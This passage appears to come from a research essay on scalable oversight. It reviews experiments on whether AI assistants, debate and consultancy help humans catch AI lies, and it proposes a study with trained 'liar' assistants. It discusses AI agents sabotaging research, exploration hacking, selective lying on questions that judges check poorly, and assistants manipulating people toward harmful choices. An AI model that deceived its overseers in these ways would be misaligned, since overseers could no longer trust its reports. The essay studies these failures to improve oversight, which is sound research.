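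On average, research made participants more confident in the wrong answers, when it should have made them doubt those answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to look for and favor information that fits their existing beliefs. When participants found no evidence contradicting GPT-4, they often took that as support for it. One who had struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

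Participants can reasonably become more confident after finding no contradiction. Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A participant who starts out 75% confident and finds nothing should then be 81% confident. But they should also reject the exposed 30% of wrong answers, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. It rose instead, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to weak searches. Only 12 of the answers were wrong, so misleading websites on a few topics could also have contributed. A group that researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers would have helped separate these explanations.

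The guidance was also poor. Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 wrong answers and thought that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results concern two simple methods and are little evidence against more elaborate ones, such as multi-turn debates.

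### Has any method beaten open consultancy?

GPT-4 chose its own answers in the main experiment, so the group without guidance was using open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. Their version of this baseline was easier than the one originally proposed, in which the consultant would first be trained to convince the judge.

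Most of the newer experiments don't change this. Carro and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser before human judges, but they assigned the adviser a side to argue. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic could improve on open consultancy, but their judges were AI models.

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues is a partial counterexample. On the sentences where the AI was least certain, people who saw its search results and quotations did significantly better than people who saw its verdict and confidence (p = 0.043). Showing people the AI's verdict resembles open consultancy, although a consultant would also argue for its answer. Quotations stopped helping once participants had more practice.

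In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people who saw the AI's two most likely answers scored 38.3% on the items where the AI was least confident, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. On the 122 items in that test, the gap is less than one question. The experiment also didn't include people who saw only the AI's preferred answer. So none of these studies shows a method clearly beating open consultancy with human judges, and few made the comparison.

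### Five claims and the evidence behind them

A result about accuracy can turn into a claim about honesty when someone else cites it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long safety plan from Google DeepMind, is careful when it reports that people using OpenAI's code critics caught more bugs than people without them. That is a claim about uplift, supported by a measurement of uplift. The plan is looser when it contrasts scalable oversight, which it calls "amplified oversight", with other approaches by describing amplified oversight's methods as having "both theoretical underpinnings and empirical validation".

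The table compares that statement with four others. A claim is "supported" if the evidence measured what the claim is about, and a "shift" if the evidence is mainly about accuracy but the claim depends on honesty. These examples are illustrations and can't show how common each kind is.

| Source | Claim | What the evidence measured | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Oversight methods have "empirical validation" | Flaws found with AI critics, and judges' accuracy in debates | Shift |
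| Bowman and colleagues | Earlier work showed that models help people in settings "relevant to scalable oversight" | Flaws found with critics that had no incentive to hide them | Partly supported |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate is "a viable path toward scalable human oversight" | Judges' accuracy before and after debates with assigned sides | Partly supported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Judges are less accurate with a single adviser than with debate if the adviser must defend the wrong answer half the time | Judges' accuracy under those conditions | Supported |
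| *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* | Debate "improves accuracy" when debaters have information that judges lack | Judges' accuracy in debates about hidden texts | Supported |

The theory behind debate is about incentives, which the experiments with critics didn't test. Debates with assigned sides do measure how often the truth wins, but the DeepMind plan describes those results as mixed. The plan's phrase "theoretical underpinnings and empirical validation" can therefore suggest that experiments have confirmed the theory. Its section on debate is more careful. It says that debate works only if keeping up a lie is harder than refuting one, and that whether this is true remains "a major focus of current work".

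Bowman and colleagues had a stronger basis for their claim about the earlier work on critiques, since people did find more flaws with help. The word "relevant" leaves open how much this matters for oversight, and they listed the limits of their own experiment at length. A reader could still miss that the critics in the earlier work had no incentive to mislead people.

The claim by Carro and colleagues is more relevant to honesty, because one side in each of their debates defended a falsehood. Judges became significantly more accurate, but the assistant's incentive to be honest depends on how often the truth beats the falsehood at the end, not on how much judges improve. The reported percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges chose the true answer after the debate. If the judges had been guessing, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six. The result is good evidence that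 debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but weak evidence that a debater would gain by defending the truth.

Zhang and colleagues avoid overstating the evidence by including the crucial condition, that the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A reader can then see that an adviser who chose its own answers might do better. (The debates in which GPT-4 replaced human debaters, which they also cite, are an exception.)

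### A safety case that separates the assumptions

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company would train the agent through debate, and would then have to defend four claims:

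1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A system that plays the game that well gives wrong answers only a small share of the time.
3. Continued training while the system is in use keeps that share small.
4. In this setting, that many errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim is about incentives. Buhl and colleagues divide it into parts, and experiments with human judges are mainly relevant to one of them, the assumption that people make few systematic errors on the questions debaters bring to them. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing this assumption with trial debates on questions that have known answers. But they don't know how low the error rate has to be, and results from mathematics, for example, may not apply to questions that nobody can check.

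The first claim could be false even if every judge were perfect. A debater might avoid certain good arguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, which is called *exploration hacking*. For example, it might withhold a counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable safeguard against this a major gap. Measuring judges' accuracy would not reveal the problem, because judges can't respond to arguments they never see.

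For the fourth claim, they assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible, as if the system had chosen where to fail. This covers a system that lies selectively, but the argument then works only where a few errors can't do much harm, so they restrict the agent to a data center with no outside connection and reset it regularly.

Buhl and colleagues also define honesty as giving correct answers, so their argument doesn't need to distinguish lies from mistakes. But a research paper could contain only true statements and still mislead its readers, and they acknowledge that simple debates about a paper's accuracy might miss this. They conclude that their sketch can't yet support a strong argument for safety.

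Most oversight methods break a large question into smaller ones and rely on a person to judge each one correctly. In AI research, even the smaller questions may be hard to answer correctly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether the next AI agent is *scheming*, or secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about the answer. Breaking up the task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true in alignment research remains an open question.

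### The case for measuring uplift first

Experiments on accuracy are still worth running early to find out whether an assistant can help people reach better judgments, because even an honest assistant that can't do so is of little use to an overseer. The DeepMind plan also cites an argument that debate may help only judges above some minimum level of ability, and experiments are needed to learn whether people meet that minimum.

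Many researchers also state the limits of their results clearly. Xu and colleagues, for example, write that accuracy on a fixed set of questions is not enough, and that oversight also has to hold up when circumstances change and when training pushes a model to exploit weaknesses in the oversight. In such cases, the problem arises mainly when someone repeats the headline result without the qualifications.

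Although a method must produce uplift to be useful, it can create good incentives without it, as the earlier example of the distrustful judge illustrates. If researchers discarded every method without uplift, they might reject some that would reward honesty.

A method that helps people with ordinary questions may not help them recognize deception. Xu and colleagues tested one in which an AI model split each question into smaller steps and people answered the steps it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on reading questions and 18 on very hard academic ones, but did not rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The samples were small, but the researchers plausibly suggest that this was because the steps dealt with what a conversation was about and not with whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

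## A study that measures both

The quiz experiment in which Claude argued for right and wrong answers nearly measured both uplift and the incentive to be honest. But Claude lied only when instructed to, and it did not choose the questions. A fuller study would add an assistant that has practiced lying and one that chooses when to lie.

One suitable task is answering questions about a long technical manual. Each question has two possible answers, and specialists with unlimited time have agreed on the right one. The questions fall into four categories, based on what a judge must do to check an answer: find one passage, combine several passages, do a calculation, or confirm that the manual never mentions something. The assistant has read the whole manual. Judges can search it, but they have only ten minutes per question and get about 70% right on their own. Each judge answers ten questions,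 once before talking with the assistant and once afterward.

### Five conditions

Researchers randomly assign judges to work alone or with one of three assistants. In the fifth condition, the AI answers without a judge.

**Judge alone.** These judges also answer each question twice and get the same total time, because people may improve on a second look. Their final accuracy is the baseline for measuring uplift. This group also shows how hard the questions are. In the trip-planning study that Liu reanalyzed, accuracy after misleading advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, but people's first answers had already varied in much the same way. Complexity seemed to explain much of the difference in accuracy after the advice, but its effect was no longer significant once Liu adjusted for the first answers.

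The **AI-alone** condition gives the accuracy judges could reach by copying a helpful assistant. Researchers should also ask each of the three assistants every question neutrally, because otherwise they can't tell an assistant's lies from its mistakes. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked neutrally, so the advantage they found for true answers could have come from the model's own leaning toward those answers.

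**Helpful assistant.** This assistant tries to lead judges to the right answer and makes its usual mistakes. This condition measures both uplift and how often judges accuse an honest assistant of lying. If every assistant in the study lied, a judge who distrusted all of them would look like an excellent lie detector.

The **assigned liar** gives false answers to five of the ten questions, which the researchers pick at random, and true answers to the rest. In training, it earned a reward for every false answer that a practice judge accepted, and it practiced defending true answers just as much. On each question, some judges get true advice and others get false advice, so the truth advantage does not depend on which questions were harder. The assigned liar also has to lie in every category, including those a shrewd liar would avoid.

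The **free liar** chooses its own answers. In training, it earned 1 point for an accepted true answer, 1.5 for an accepted false one and nothing for a rejected one. This is open consultancy with a motive to lie, and it shows which questions a selective liar would lie about. It also tests the theory of when lying earns more than honesty. Researchers can use the assigned liar's acceptance rates to predict which earns more, then see what the free liar learned to do. If it lies even though honesty would earn more at the average acceptance rates, it has probably found a kind of question that judges check badly.

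### What the judges know

Judges learn how each of the three assistants behaves and that they are equally likely to get any of them, but not which one they have. All three groups therefore start with the same reasons to check the advice.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that judges also need this information before anyone can fairly call their decisions biased. A participant must have enough information to work out the best decision in principle. Of 39 studies that reported flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in even one condition.

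Suppose a trial run shows that the helpful assistant is wrong on 5% of questions, the assigned liar on 50% and the free liar on 20%. Judges should expect a quarter of the advice to be false. If false advice is equally common whether a judge's first answer was right or wrong, a judge who is less than 75% sure of that answer should switch to the assistant's, unless the conversation gives them a reason not to. A judge who was 65% sure and accepted a lie may have made a reasonable decision.

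### What to report

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after advice | Share of right first and final answers, separately for true and false advice |
| Uplift | Final accuracy with the helpful assistant minus final accuracy of judges alone |
| Catch rate | Share of false answers that judges reject, separately for lies and honest mistakes |
| Truth advantage | Acceptance of true answers minus acceptance of false ones, on the same questions |
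| Worst category | Catch rate and truth advantage in the category where judges do worst |
| Liars recognized as liars | Share of judges with a lying assistant who say it was one, beside the share who say this of the helpful assistant |

The last row needs both figures. If judges pick from the three types at the end, two of which are liars, those who guess at random will label two thirds of the liars as liars, but also two thirds of the helpful assistants.

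Asking people whether an assistant was helpful can't replace measuring their accuracy and its honesty. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people either a neutral assistant or one with a hidden goal of steering them toward a harmful choice. Between 76% and 87% of those with a manipulative assistant found it helpful. In written comments, 13% to 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the choice was about money, and 8% to 10% when it was about an emotional problem. The researchers did not ask about motives, so more people may have been suspicious.

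### How many judgments it takes

Suppose judges alone get 70% right and researchers want to detect a fall to 60% after false advice. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.60)² ≈ 353

judgments. Other versions of the formula give slightly more, so 355 is a reasonable target.

This assumes that the judgments are independent, but judgments by the same person tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are. If it is 0.05 and each person makes ten judgments, the number of judgments needed per group grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 515, which takes 52 judges.

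Detecting the same fall within each of the four categories takes about four times as many judgments. Each judge with the assigned liar provides only five judgments of false advice, so that group needs about 290 people. The group working alone needs about 155. If all three assistants have groups of 290, so that judges really are equally likely to get each one, the study needs 1,025 judges and about 1,700 hours of their time. The 106 freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues spent about as long in total.

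Even a study of this size could not measure the catch rate for honest mistakes as precisely. If the helpful assistant is wrong 5% of the time, collecting 355 judgments of wrong advice would take 355 / 0.05 = 7,100 trials, or 710 judges. The mistakes may also come from only a few questions. If all 355 judgments came from 12 questions, and answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.05, they would provide about as much information as 146 independent judgments. Planting false answers across many questions avoids both problems.

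Chance alone will make one category look worse than the others, so researchers can use half of the questions to identify the worst category and the other half to measure how bad it is.

A perfect record also leaves some uncertainty. If an assistant tells 300 lies and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. If only 60 of those lies were in the hardest category, the bound for that category is about 5%. These bounds apply only to that assistant with similar judges and questions, and a better liar might succeed far more often.

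Whether 1% is low enough depends on how much a successful lie is worth. In the earlier example, where a successful lie was worth 100 times as much as a true answer, honesty was the better strategy only if no more than 0.95% of lies succeeded. Showing that the success rate is this low, with the same confidence, would take at least 314 failed lies in a row.

### How often to lie, and whether to give feedback

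Frequent lies provide more data per judge, but they may put judges on guard. To test this, researchers could have the assigned liar give some judges only one false answer in ten. Each of these judges would assess just one false answer, so this version would need 355 judges. If they catch a smaller share of the lies, the main experiment overstates how well people would resist an assistant that seldom lies.

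Whether to give people feedback is harder to decide. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback protected people from an assistant that always lied but seemed to make them more vulnerable to one that had built up a good record. Hullman and colleagues note that people who get feedback learn about the assistant during the study, and that their beliefs take many trials to settle.

People overseeing an advanced AI system will rarely learn the right answer immediately, so the main experiment should give no feedback. A separate group could learn the truth about a few randomly chosen answers after a delay, as they would if experts reviewed a sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in their study was either authoritative or absent, while people outside the laboratory often get hints from sources they can't fully trust.

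### Making the liar stronger

A more elaborate prompt may not make an assistant much better at deceiving people. Sabour and colleagues told their two manipulative assistants that they would earn points for steering people toward harmful choices, and also gave one a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option 42.3% of the time without the list and 41.5% with it, compared with 12.8% for the neutral assistant. The points existed only in the instructions, so neither assistant had learned from experience which lies earned them.

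A stronger test would train the liar first against AI judges, which cost less than human judges, and then on conversations with people from a pilot study. The free liar especially needs data from people, or it will learn to lie on questions that AI judges check badly. Researchers should report how much training the liars had and whether their success was still rising at the end, because if it was, a real adversary would probably do better.

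Long sessions can also make an AI adviser more likely to give up defending a false answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, advisers that had to defend one gave up in 1.9% of first conversations and 13.3% of fifth ones. Leaving out the conversations in which advisers gave up could bias the results, because they may have done so when a judge argued well. It is better to report the results with and without those conversations.

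### Debriefing

Judges who know the range of assistants they might get have agreed to the possibility of being lied to, so the study needs less deception than most, but they could still leave with false beliefs. Jones and colleagues gave participants a list of every question they had answered, with the right answers. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, used hypothetical situations, and explained the best choice in each one afterward.

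For questions about a manual, the debriefing should tell judges which assistant they had and show them the passages that refute its false answers. A few follow-up questions would show whether the corrections worked. A study with false medical advice would need stronger precautions, because people might act on what they remember.

### Paying the judges

Paying judges for right answers, which Jones and colleagues did not do, is an obvious improvement, but it may not give people enough reason to check the advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. If a right answer is worth $1 more to them than a wrong one, and they would pay 10 cents to avoid the effort, they do best to accept the AI's answer unless they are at least 10 percentage points more likely to be right than the AI. A rational judge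 may therefore follow an AI that is less accurate than they are.

Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses with 180 people who identified distorted images. People with no bonus accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the image themselves 51% of the time. A bonus for every image they solved themselves cut this to 13%, but many people chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer. Limiting the bonus to images on which the AI was unsure cut it to 20%. Accuracy was 64.3% with no bonus, 63.2% with the first bonus and 65.3% with the second. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as significant, but groups of 60 are normally far too small to establish a difference of one point.

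Paying judges for accuracy also gives them less reason to check the AI as the AI improves, because a check changes the result only when the AI is wrong. Suppose a check costs a judge $1 in effort and catches any error. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the check is worth making only if a right answer pays at least $10. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, that rises to $100. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

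More complicated pay schemes don't solve the problem if they depend only on accuracy. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that under any such scheme, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Their solution is to replace some of the AI's answers with wrong ones and pay a bonus for correcting them. If 10% of answers are planted errors, a $10 bonus for correcting each one makes the same $1 check worthwhile however accurate the AI is, at an average cost of $1 per question.

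The false answers in this study already have that effect. Because a quarter of the advice is false, $4 per right answer would make the same check worthwhile. But paying only for corrections would be a mistake, because a judge choosing between two options could collect every bonus by always rejecting the advice. Yin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that reviewers never overrule a right answer.

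Paying three times as much for right answers after false advice as after true advice would fix this, because always accepting the advice would then earn the same as always rejecting it. But it would also discourage judges from relying on a good assistant, which would distort the uplift, so equal pay for every right answer is better here.

The judge's pay and the assistant's reward are separate incentives. Better pay may lead judges to catch more lies, which reduces the assistant's reward for lying. But if judges can't find a flaw however hard they try, paying them more doesn't change that reward. Researchers should therefore record how long judges spend checking and which passages they open, to tell whether a lie succeeded because the judge didn't check or because checking didn't expose it.
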